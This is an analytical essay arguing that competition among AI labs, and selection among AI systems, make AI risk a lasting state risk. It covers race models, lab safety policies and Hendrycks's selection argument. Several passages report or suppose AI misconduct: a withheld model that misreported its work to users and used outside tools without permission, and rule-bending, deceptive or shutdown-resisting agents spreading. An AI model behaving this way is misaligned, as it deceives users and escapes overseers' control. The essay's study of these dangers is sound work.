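# Competition and natural selection as a lasting source of AI risk

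## One dangerous passage or a lasting hazard

Much of the research on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) concerns existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or the permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could have been worth. Researchers often debate how likely such a catastrophe is and what would cause it, but they say less about how long the danger would last. There are two quite different views on this. In the first, humanity faces a single dangerous period when it builds machines more capable than people, and if it survives that period, the danger is over. In the second, the danger lasts as long as firms, states and eventually AI systems compete with one another. This competition rewards whatever spreads and gradually erodes human control or human values, so surviving the first ten years doesn't guarantee safety after that.

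Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, set out the first picture in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which describes the arrival of powerful AI as a rite of passage. Borrowing from the astronomer Carl Sagan, he imagines thousands of worlds where a species learns to use tools, gets through industrialisation and nuclear weapons, and then meets its "hardest and final challenge" when it learns to make machines that think. The word "final" implies that a species that copes with this challenge has passed the danger. But earlier in the essay, Amodei also describes much of the second picture. If one company holds back, he writes, others will build the technology nearly as fast, and if the democracies hold back, authoritarian states will carry on. With trillions of dollars a year to be made, even simple restraints are politically difficult to impose. He calls this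 "the trap". Unless something else changed, the same firms and states would have the same reasons to push ahead after the final challenge as before it.

### Risks of passing through and risks of staying put

A catastrophe is existential if humanity can never recover from it, just as a book is lost for good if a fire burns the only manuscript. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that a war that killed everybody would be many times worse than one that killed 99% of humanity, because it would also prevent everything that might have come afterwards.

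Much AI safety research aims at alignment, which means that an AI system pursues what its developers, its users, or people in general want it to pursue. An estate agent who pushes for a quick sale when the seller wants a good price is misaligned in this sense, however skilled. These groups of people can want different things. A system that does exactly what its owner wants may help that owner ruin a competitor, so alignment alone may not end competition between owners.

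To compare dangers over time, we need the hazard rate, which is the chance of catastrophe in a given period if none has happened before it. For example, a healthy person in their early twenties in a developed country has roughly a 0.07% chance of dying within the year. Nick Bostrom (2026) calculates in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that if this rate never rose, the person could expect to live about another 1,400 years (1 divided by 0.0007). People die much sooner because the hazard rises with age. We can't infer much about a lifespan from one year's rate unless we know how the rate will change, and the same is true of a civilisation.

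In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Bostrom also drew the distinction behind these two pictures. A transition risk, or "step risk", is a danger that people meet once, in passing from one condition to another. A state risk lasts as long as a condition lasts, so exposure to it grows with time. His more recent paper gives an example of both. A patient with severe heart disease takes a transition risk by having a bypass operation, which carries a high chance of dying on the table but offers many good years if it works. Leaving the disease alone exposes the patient to a state risk, because the small daily chance of a fatal attack adds up.

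How best to respond to a risk depends partly on whether it is a state risk or a step risk. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, uses asteroids as an example of a state risk. Without any means of deflecting them, the chance that one of a given size hits the Earth by 2030 is higher than the chance by 2029. Delay adds to the danger, which is a reason to end a state risk soon. The total danger of a step risk does not generally depend on how long the transition takes, so going slowly may be wise or foolish depending on the case. The entry lists AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a commentary on Bostrom's book, he judged the state risks of waiting in a world without superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) to be low compared with the step risk of building it.

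A transition can also leave a state risk behind. The invention of nuclear weapons was a transition, and every year since has carried some chance of nuclear war. Bostrom's 2026 paper shows how much this possibility matters, though he does not use it for that purpose. In his simplest model, people face a yearly chance of dying of m0 before superintelligence and m1 after a successful launch. Leaving quality of life aside, launching at once lengthens the average life of people now alive if the chance that the launch kills everyone is below 1 − m1/m0. Bostrom puts remaining life expectancy at 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, which gives a cut-off of about 97%. The cut-off is that high almost entirely because m1 is so small. If m1 were half of m0, the cut-off would fall to 50%, and if the two were equal, no risk at all would be worth taking. Someone who expects the launch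 to open a long contest among powerful AI systems disagrees with Bostrom's value for m1, but could accept the rest of the calculation.

Such a contest requires a multipolar world, in which several independent powers, human or AI, compete and none can control the rest. A lake that five villages fish, where no village can limit the catch of the other four, is multipolar on a small scale. Bostrom calls the opposite a singleton, a world in which a single authority makes decisions at the highest level and can prevent threats to its position. The lake would be roughly like a singleton if it had one owner who could keep out poachers. The term does not imply approval, since the owner may manage the lake badly. But a danger that comes from rivalry among the villages is a state risk of the multipolar arrangement, and it goes away under a single owner.

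### The time of perils

Many people who think existential risk is high today also think it will fall to a very low level if humanity survives a limited period. This view is called the time of perils hypothesis. The name comes from Sagan, who imagined that some civilisations see the danger in their new powers, set limits, and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others perish. The researcher Carl Shulman, quoted in the EA Forum's *Time of perils*, expects the period to last a few centuries.

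Well-known estimates support the first half of the hypothesis. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median of 19% for human extinction by the same date. These are careful guesses, and there is no record of past extinctions of technological civilisations to check them against. The second half, the fall in risk, gets much less attention, although a simple calculation shows that the hypothesis depends mostly on it.

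Ord and Thomas Adamczewski devised the calculation, and the philosopher David Thorstad developed it, first as Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, and then in a journal article, *High risk, low reward* (2023). The basic version makes three assumptions. Every century of human existence has the same value, v. Every century carries the same risk of catastrophe, r. And every catastrophe is an extinction, after which there is no more value. The chance of surviving this century is then 1 − r, the chance of surviving this one and the next is (1 − r)², and so on. Adding up v times each of these chances, without end, gives the expected value of the future:

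v(1 − r)/r

If v is the value of one century, the whole future is worth 4v at a risk of 20% per century and 999v at a risk of 0.1%.

Suppose somebody can remove a fraction f of this century's risk but has no effect on any later century. This raises humanity's chance of surviving the century by f times r. Survival is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for the centuries after it, which adds up to v/r. The action is therefore worth fr times v/r, which equals fv whatever the level of risk. Halving a 20% risk adds 0.5v, and so does halving a 2% risk. The first raises the chance of survival by ten percentage points when survival is worth 5v, while the second raises it by one point when survival is worth 50v.

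On these assumptions, halving this century's risk is worth the same whether the risk is high or low, though most people would expect it to be worth more when the risk is high. The result changes if later centuries can carry a different risk from this one. If this century's risk is again 20% but every later century's is 0.1%, halving this century's risk still raises the chance of survival by ten percentage points. But surviving this century is now worth 1,000v, so the gain is worth 100v. That is two hundred times as much as before, and only the risk in later centuries has changed.

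That example has the perils ending after one century. Thorstad also works out what happens when they last for N centuries at risk r, followed by a lower risk for good. With S for the value of a future at the lower risk, removing a fraction f of this century's risk is worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + r(1 − r)^(N−1)fS

The first part is the action's gain during the perilous centuries, and it can never exceed v. Any very large gain must come from the second part, which weights the value of the safe future by the chance that humanity survives the N − 1 perilous centuries still to come. With a 20% risk each century, that chance shrinks quickly as N grows. The table gives Thorstad's results for an action that removes a tenth of this century's risk.

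| Later risk per century | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

(The article's running text gives 160 centuries for a two-century peril followed by a risk of 0.1%. The formula and the article's own table give 16.)

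Thorstad concludes from this that the perilous period must be short and the later risk very low. Once the period approaches 50 centuries, or the later risk approaches even 1% per century, he finds it hard to see how any further adjustment could make the action enormously valuable. He compares this to one person's life. Someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend, and a long and happy life to look forward to after it, has a 64% chance of surviving the weekend and should do a great deal to survive it. Someone who faces the same daily risk for a year will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might as well enjoy the time.

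Changing the other assumptions raises the value of reducing risk by less than one might hope. If the risk is a constant 20% per century and the Nth century from now is worth N times as much as this one, removing a tenth of this century's risk is still worth only 0.5v. If value grows with the square of N, the figure is 4.5v. Thorstad also considers an action that lowers the risk in every century at once. An institution that permanently controlled competition would be such an action. Removing nine tenths of a 20% risk in every century is worth 45v, less than half of the 100v gained by halving this century's risk alone when near-safety follows. The gain is no larger because a 2% risk per century remains, and at that rate a civilisation lasts about 50 centuries on average.

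The third assumption, that every catastrophe is an extinction, doesn't fit competition well, because people could gradually lose control of their institutions and still survive. The arithmetic still works if r is the chance, in each century, of passing the point after which most of the future's value can't be recovered, though that point would be harder to date than an extinction.

### A reason for the danger to end

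Thorstad concludes that the time of perils hypothesis lacks good support. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* replies that his conclusion needs more than doubt. The very large future contributes little to the expected value only if one thinks the chance of ever getting the risk close to zero is itself close to zero. The numbers above support this. Suppose a person gives a one-in-ten chance to a safe future with a risk of 0.1% per century, and a nine-in-ten chance to a permanent risk of 20% per century. Halving this century's risk is then worth a tenth of 100v plus nine tenths of 0.5v, or a little over 10v, which is about twenty times its value if the danger is certain to be permanent. The reply seems right, but it leaves open how to justify the one-in-ten estimate.

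Many people accept the hypothesis because of AI. Thorstad notes that AI might end the perils, for example by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage the risks, but he sets this argument aside as too large for one paper. In a comment on Riley Harris's summary of the article, one reader complained that this omits the main reason most believers have for the hypothesis.

David Bernard, writing for the think tank Rethink Priorities, examined the AI version and broke it into 18 premises, without claiming that all of them are strictly necessary. Three matter most here. An aligned AI must be able to deal with any misaligned AI that somebody builds later. It must stay aligned indefinitely, through successive versions and against tampering. And an AI that faithfully follows its developers' intentions must never be controlled by a bad actor. Each premise has to hold for all later time,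 and each becomes harder to believe as the number of independent developers grows. A laboratory that solves alignment once satisfies none of the three unless its success also determines what everybody else does afterwards.

Thorstad raises a more general difficulty for anyone who thinks the present is unusually dangerous. People who think this usually blame powerful new technology. Later technology will probably be even more powerful, so their reasoning suggests that the risk will rise, unless they can explain how humanity will learn to manage it. Those who fear AI because nobody yet knows how to align it have at least the outline of an explanation: the problem is technical, and someone may find a solution that others can copy. That explanation does not work for those who fear AI because of competition, since rivals with aligned systems would still compete. If they also expect the danger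 to pass, they need a reason to think that the competition will end or stop being dangerous.

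## Races that leave every competitor worse off

Rivals can harm one another badly without any of them wanting to. Suppose five villages that share a lake agree to limit their catch. A village that breaks the limit catches three extra tonnes of fish, but the damage to the stock reduces every village's catch, including its own, by one tonne. Each village therefore gains two tonnes by cheating, however many of the others cheat. But if all five cheat, each gains three tonnes and loses five. This is a coordination failure, an outcome that every party likes less than another they could have reached together. Cleverer villagers would do no better, because each village is already making the best choice for itself.

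In the well-known essay *Meditations on Moloch*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2014) describes what he calls multipolar traps. Competitors all want more of one thing, and one of them finds a way to get it by sacrificing something else they value. That competitor pulls ahead, and the others make the same sacrifice to catch up. They end up level again, but without the thing they gave up. The examples in *Notes From Moloch*, a set of excerpts from the essay, include overfishing and the Malthusian trap, in which a population grows until it has used up whatever surplus made life comfortable. Alexander uses the name Moloch, an ancient god of child sacrifice, for whatever keeps a system going when everybody in it hates it. Nobody is in charge of such a system, and giving it a name makes that easier to see.

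Alexander thinks that spare resources, physical limits and coordination limit these traps. A fishing village has little reason to cheat when it has more fish than it can eat, and it can't cheat by much if its boats are small. He expects technology to weaken all three restraints. He seems right about the first two, since bigger boats let villages catch more fish, which then uses up the surplus. The effect on coordination is less clear, because technology also makes it easier to check who is keeping an agreement.

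In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson had already described a case in which nobody needs to choose the bad result. He imagines colonists spreading from star to star. Each colony grows for a time and then launches "seeds" towards stars further out. If nobody can enforce a claim to an unsettled star, whoever arrives first gets it. Colonists who linger to enjoy their gains fall behind, so the only ones left at the frontier are those whose way of life lets them sustain the highest speed. A colonist may see all this and refuse to take part, but then somebody else will settle the frontier.

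This selection needs many generations to work. *Space races*, a later paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that Hanson assumed short hops between stars, and that settlers who travel very long distances would go through few generations and might behave differently. Hanson (2008) also wrote that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate. Genes coordinate within a body and animals within a tribe, but beyond that they mostly compete. Some disadvantages would remain even among rivals who coordinated well, but this section covers cases that an agreement could fix.

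### A model of the race to build AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first AI. Each team's capability c is a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

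A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e is 1. Dropping every precaution gains a team one point, so skill usually decides the race if μ is 10, while recklessness usually does if μ is 0.1.

The authors look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, no team knows how capable anybody is, including itself. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the gain is εse/μ. But the team would sometimes have won anyway, and in those cases it is now more likely to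 cause a disaster. That costs ε/n. The gain equals the cost when

s = μ/(en)

and if this comes to 1 or more, the teams take every precaution. The chance of disaster is 1 − s, so it rises with enmity and with the number of teams.

The model also has a case where each team knows only its own capability and one where each team knows every team's capability. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas with μ set to 1.

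| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everybody knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Enmity has the expected effect, but more surprisingly, the safest condition in every row is the one in which capabilities are unknown. A team that knows it is weak will take risks because it has little chance of winning otherwise. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but its safety level is only its lead over the second team divided by e. If the second team is close behind, the leader drops most of its precautions to stay in front.

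Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. More teams can then make the race safer, because only weak teams take big risks and a weak team rarely beats a large field. With μ (the importance of skill) at 5 and e (the enmity between teams) at 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Armstrong and colleagues still recommend that teams merge where they can, and suggest building trust between teams and favouring lines of research in which recklessness brings little advantage.

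The race in the model ends when one competitor wins, so its danger is a transition risk. Real AI companies keep releasing new AI systems, and so far none has won permanently.

### One race and ten races

A smaller example makes the effect of repetition easier to see. Two laboratories each choose to work carefully or hastily. A careful laboratory's system is safe with probability 0.95, and a hasty one's with probability 0.80. A hasty laboratory beats a careful one 80% of the time, and if both make the same choice, each wins half the time. Each laboratory values its own safe win at 1, a safe win by the rival at 0.3, and a disaster at 0.

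If the first laboratory is hasty and its rival careful, the first wins safely with probability 0.8 × 0.8, which contributes 0.64 to its expected value. The rival wins safely with probability 0.2 × 0.95, and the first laboratory values that outcome at 0.3, which adds about 0.06 for a total of 0.70. The table gives the first laboratory's expected value in all four cases.

| | Rival careful | Rival hasty |
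|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Hasty | 0.70 | 0.52 |

The laboratories face the same problem as the villages. Haste is the better choice for each laboratory whatever the other does, so both choose it and get 0.52 each, although each would get 0.62 if neither did.

If each laboratory instead values a safe win by the other at 0.9, care is the better choice whatever the rival does, though only barely against a hasty rival (0.766 to 0.760). When that value is between about 0.58 and 0.87, each laboratory does best by making the same choice as its rival, so its decision depends on what it expects the rival to do. In this range, an agreement to take care can work without penalties, provided each side can see whether the other is keeping it.

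If the race happens ten times and both laboratories are hasty each time, the chance of avoiding a disaster is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. If both are careful each time, it is about 60%. A repeated race is therefore a state risk, with a hazard rate of 20% per race for hasty laboratories and 5% for careful ones. Even careful laboratories will probably meet a disaster if they race long enough. After 14 races, their chance of having avoided one is below 50%.

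The 11% figure applies if the laboratories treat every race as the only one. A laboratory that considers later races has more to lose, because a disaster would end those too. With the original values, and with each later race counting as much as the present one, care is the best response to a careful rival in the first eight of the ten races. In the last two, haste is better whatever the rival does. If both laboratories were careful in the first eight races and hasty in the last two, their chance of surviving all ten would be about 42%. This reasoning applies only to a laboratory that expects to stay in business after losing a race. If one defeat would ruin it, it has no later races to protect and is nearly in the position of Hanson's colonists.

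### What laboratories did in 2025 and 2026

Some companies have planned for the race in their safety rules. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out its safeguards for models with dangerous capabilities. The new version let it relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause, on the grounds that Anthropic would add little to a danger someone else had already created.

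These clauses match the middle range of the two-laboratory example, where each laboratory does best to rush if the other is rushing. Each clause may be reasonable for the company that adopts it. But if every company has one, a single reckless developer can release all the others from their safeguards. OpenAI's conditions would limit this somewhat.

OpenAI's conduct in September 2026 fits the race model less well. The company had been releasing models very quickly. Gangwar (2026) recounts in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that GPT-6 Astra came out early in the month and two more GPT-6 models followed within weeks. A stronger model, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in October, but OpenAI shelved it. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed the model had fallen short on safety.

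In the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) gave the reasons for withholding the model. It was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but worse than the previous model in two ways. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had done, and it continued working without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. A laboratory that always benefited from rushing would have released it. But paying customers would also notice these faults, so OpenAI may have had commercial reasons to hold the model back. OpenAI also lost little by waiting, since GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November.

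Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that commercial incentives were making the risks of AI worse and that companies should slow down. The only step he committed Anthropic to taking alone was giving outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. The steps that would slow development depended on agreement among companies and then among governments, as a model of such races would predict.

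Two months later, Amodei (2026) went further, announcing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had put off pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment work. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling this a very substantial delay, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

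The forecasters at the AI Futures Project judged the delay's effect to be much smaller. In their model, it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which they think is a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The two judgements are compatible, because a company can lose customers by releasing a product late even if its research continues almost as before. But if the delay slows progress so little, it is weak evidence that a laboratory will make large sacrifices alone.

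Amodei also wants a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build better ones. Anthropic will wait 14 days on its own, as an experiment. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran both waiting periods through the AI Futures Project's model and found that 60 days would delay superintelligence by about four months and 14 days by 37 days. The delays are modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both are much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped for in September. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who had compared the race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, compares Amodei's proposal to slowing to 85 km/h in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026).

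The gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days gives some indication of how much competition shortens the wait. Amodei thinks everyone should wait the longer period, but he won't do it alone. He also rejects a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In the model's terms, he places a low value on a win by those states, even if their AI is safe.

Roger Dearnaley, in a comment on StanislavKrym's post, argues that Anthropic should not stop alone if things have an 80% chance of going well when it moves fast and only a 60% chance when somebody else does. The arithmetic is sound, but every laboratory can believe that it is the safest one. If they all do, each has a reason other than greed to hurry, and the race is as fast as before.

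The companies have also begun to coordinate. Six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord with the White House in September. On 3 December they agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, with further deadlines in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026). The accord is nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026), and there is no penalty for missing a deadline (Faisal, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, 2026).

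If rushing is a company's best choice whatever its rivals do, an agreement like this changes nothing. In the middle range it could help a good deal, because auditors can reassure each company that its rivals are being careful. Ideally, they would do this without revealing how capable each company's models are, since Armstrong and colleagues found that such information can increase the risk. Chinese laboratories are not part of the agreement, and a permanent one would have to include them.

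### When competition rewards care

In the models above, precautions slow a laboratory down. Amodei argues that competition can also make companies more careful, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". Companies can copy safety methods that others publish. Talented people prefer to work for responsible employers, and he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He thinks customers and the press sometimes have the same effect. He also calls the race to the bottom "very real".

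The two-laboratory example shows how strong this effect would need to be. If a hasty laboratory beat a careful one 60% of the time instead of 80%, care would be the better choice whatever the rival did, even if a rival's safe win were worth only 0.3. Customers who avoid unreliable models and engineers who avoid reckless employers might together lower the hasty laboratory's chance of winning by that much.

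There is some evidence that investors don't punish restraint. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after Amodei announced the delay and the waiting period. One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially as the shares had fallen below their issue price the week before.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front to have this influence, and that staying there pushes others to go faster too. Amodei admits the tension. Mowshowitz also considers Anthropic's standards far too low. If so, a race to match them would still end badly.

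The market can reward only safety that somebody can observe. If a model lies about its work, customers will soon notice and its developer will lose sales. But a fault that does no harm until models are much more powerful doesn't reduce its developer's sales before then, so a laboratory that spends months looking for such faults still falls behind one that doesn't.

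## The argument that natural selection favours selfish AI

In the race models, people decide how careful to be. But competition also acts on the AI systems themselves, because companies copy and improve some systems and abandon others. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, thinks this is a form of natural selection and that it will tend to favour systems that act against human interests. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues roughly as follows:

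1. Populations of AI systems meet the conditions for evolution by natural selection.
2. Competition between companies and between states weakens the safeguards people place on AI, so natural selection becomes a dominant force in deciding which systems spread.
3. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.
4. Therefore the most influential AI systems will tend to be selfish.

Hendrycks presents the paper's conclusion as something evolution could bring about, but in lecture slides with the same title he claims outright that advanced AIs will be selfish.

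He uses "selfish" in a technical sense. Behaviour is selfish if it spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. The information is genes in an animal, and code or design in an AI system. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mother ready to mate again sooner. This spreads the genes behind the behaviour, though the lions don't intend it to. By the same standard, an AI system that takes over somebody's job often behaves selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, gives the example of an AI that helps people build more intelligent systems that are harder for humans to interpret.

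Such a broad definition makes the conclusion easier to reach but less alarming. A spreadsheet program that replaces a roomful of clerks comes close to meeting it. The danger comes mostly from narrower traits, such as deceiving people, resisting shutdown and seeking power. Hendrycks expects competition to favour these too, since an agent that can break the law when nobody will notice has more options than one that never breaks it. But in an appendix he accepts that selfishness doesn't entail power-seeking or self-preservation, and that either can reduce an agent's chances of spreading. So a reader could agree with all four steps and still want a separate argument that the selfish systems will be dangerous.

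### Why altruism among animals may not help people

Evolution has also produced a great deal of kindness, which is an obvious objection to the third premise. Vampire bats, for example, regurgitate blood for members of their group that failed to feed that night. Hendrycks reviews the main explanations for such behaviour and concludes that the same mechanisms would lead AI systems to help one another but not people.

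One explanation is kin selection. A gene for helping relatives can spread because the relatives probably carry it too. It spreads when the benefit to the relative, multiplied by their relatedness, exceeds the helper's loss. (Hendrycks's paper reverses this inequality, but the mistake doesn't affect his point.) People share very little information with AI systems in this sense. Hendrycks writes that we are much more closely related to cows, and we wouldn't want AIs to treat us as we treat cows. Two copies of the same model would be very close kin.

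Kin selection favours helping only when the help produces more copies of the tendency to help. AI models share a lot of information with us because they learn from human writing, but a person who survives thanks to a helpful AI doesn't carry the AI's tendency to help in their genes. They can spread that tendency only by choosing to keep and copy the AI, which is closer to reciprocity.

In reciprocity, one individual helps another expecting to be repaid, or to earn a reputation that attracts help from others. Hendrycks thinks this would protect people only while they have something to offer. Humans cooperate with each other all the time but rarely with ravens, because ravens can do little for us. He makes the same point about trade in the slides.

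Group selection, in which cooperative groups beat uncooperative ones, would favour mixed groups of humans and AIs only if the humans contributed something. It can also worsen relations between groups, as in chimpanzees, which are often generous within their own troop but vicious towards others.

Hendrycks argues that very intelligent systems could be relied on to work out what is right and do it only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and AIs that know them act on them. The second condition is less certain than it sounds, because a system that wanted to maximise the total pleasure in the world might conclude that humans use too much space and energy, and replace them with digital minds. He puts more hope in incentives, artificial consciences and institutions, all of which people would have to build deliberately.

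These replies are fairly convincing for AI systems that no longer need people, but much weaker for systems that people can still choose to copy or delete, because those systems spread best by being useful to humans. The third premise therefore depends heavily on the second.

### The conditions for natural selection

In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the biologist Richard Lewontin gave the standard statement of what natural selection requires. Individuals must differ (variation), offspring must resemble their parents (heredity), and some variants must survive and reproduce at higher rates than others (differential fitness). For AI, a variant's fitness is how often people or other systems copy, imitate or keep it, compared with other variants.

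The Lewontin conditions are very general. They specify no mechanism of inheritance, so both genes and habits that people learn from each other can evolve. They also don't require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can eat will still evolve if one divides faster. Spare resources therefore don't stop selection, though Alexander thought they limit destructive competition, and they may well do so for people who can choose to relax.

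AI systems clearly vary, and some spread faster than others. Heredity is more doubtful, because a company may train a new model from scratch without copying anything from the old one's network. Hendrycks replies that the company will still reuse the designs, data and training environments that worked before, and that imitation also counts as heredity. He gives the example of Microsoft, which built Internet Explorer's replacement on the technology behind Google's Chrome after losing its users to Chrome.

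The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's standard for heredity, in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007), supports this reply. Parents and offspring need only be more alike than individuals picked at random from the two generations. Successive models from one company surely meet that standard. However, a trait evolves by natural selection only if that particular trait is heritable. A new model may inherit its predecessor's skill at programming without inheriting its tendency to lie. The tendency seems more likely to pass on if the company builds the new model by modifying the old one, or trains it on the old one's output, than if it starts again with different feedback.

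Godfrey-Smith also shows that a population can meet all three conditions without changing. In his example, which he adapts from the philosopher Robert Brandon by adjusting the numbers, a population of twelve has four rich people, four in the middle and four poor. Two of the rich have two children each, two of the poor have none, and everybody else has one. Richer parents also tend to have richer children, so selection should make the population richer. But some of the children end up poorer than their parents, which cancels the effect of selection and leaves the next generation with the same distribution of wealth.

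This matters for the first premise because developers try to do something similar with AI when they take a system that has spread and train its successor to be more honest or obedient. In the appendix, where Hendrycks states the conditions precisely, he follows Godfrey-Smith and requires that variation be passed on without this sort of bias. Safety training is such a bias, so the outcome depends on how strong it is compared with selection.

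### The Price equation and a worked example

An equation that George Price published in 1970 separates the two effects. If z is the amount of some trait that an individual has, the average amount changes from one generation to the next by

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

The left side is the change in the population's average value of the trait, z. On the right side, w is an individual's fitness, meaning its contribution to the next generation divided by the average contribution. The first term, Cov(w, z), is the covariance of fitness and the trait, and it represents selection. It is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more copies than average, and negative if they leave fewer. The second term, E(wΔz), represents transmission. Δz is the difference in the trait between an individual and its offspring, and E(wΔz) is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of offspring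 each individual leaves. Developers' corrections affect this second term.

Hendrycks cites the Price equation to show that natural selection isn't confined to biology. He is right about that, but we can't use the equation to predict what AI will become without supplying numbers. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, stresses that it is an identity, true by definition, and makes no prediction. Critics have compared it to a footballer's remark that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that this is exactly what somebody new to football needs to know. *Natural Selection beyond Life?*, a workshop report, is less favourable, and notes that the equation may be of limited use outside a well-defined case.

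Suppose that 10% of AI agents bend rules when it helps them finish a task, and that these agents spread 1.1 times as fast as the rest. Selection raises their share to only 10.9% in the first generation, but the ratio of rule-benders to other agents grows by a factor of 1.1 every generation. It starts at 1 to 9 and reaches about 13 to 1 after 50 generations, when about 93% of agents bend rules.

Now let developers find and correct a share m of the rule-benders in each generation, after which those agents and their copies behave like the rest. If p is the share of rule-benders in one generation, the share in the next is

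1.1(1 − m)p / (1 + 0.1p)

When rule-benders are rare, their share grows only if 1.1(1 − m) is greater than 1, so they die out if m is more than 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. If m is lower, their share settles at 1 − 11m. Their share starts at 10% in each case in the table.

| Share corrected per generation | Rule-benders after 50 generations | Rule-benders in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93% | 100% |
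| 2% | 67% | 78% |
| 5% | 32% | 45% |
| 8% | 11% | 12% |
| 10% | 4% | 0% |

With 5% correction, the two terms of the Price equation cancel at a share of 45%, where selection adds about 2.4 percentage points per generation and correction removes the same amount.

In every row, agents differ, copies resemble their originals, and rule-benders spread faster, so the Lewontin conditions for selection hold. Yet rule-bending takes over completely in the first row and disappears in the last. Hendrycks partly allows for this, saying that evolution by natural selection is assured once the conditions hold but that its intensity remains open. The example shows that this leaves the outcome open too, since a modest amount of correction can determine whether rule-benders take over the population or disappear.

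He also has good reasons to doubt that correction will stay strong enough. The greater the rule-benders' advantage, the higher the rate of correction needed to eliminate them. If they spread 1.5 times as fast as other agents, developers would have to correct a third of them each generation. Correcting 10% would leave rule-benders at 70% of all agents in the long run.

Hendrycks also points out that evolution depends on the number of generations, and that AI systems could eventually modify themselves hundreds or thousands of times an hour. Suppose developers correct 20% of rule-benders a month, and the advantage per generation is still 1.1. If a generation lasts a month, this easily removes the trait. But if a generation lasts a day, the same effort corrects only about 0.7% of rule-benders per generation, and about 92% of agents end up bending rules. So developers who work at a human pace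 could lose control of a trait even if they stay just as careful.

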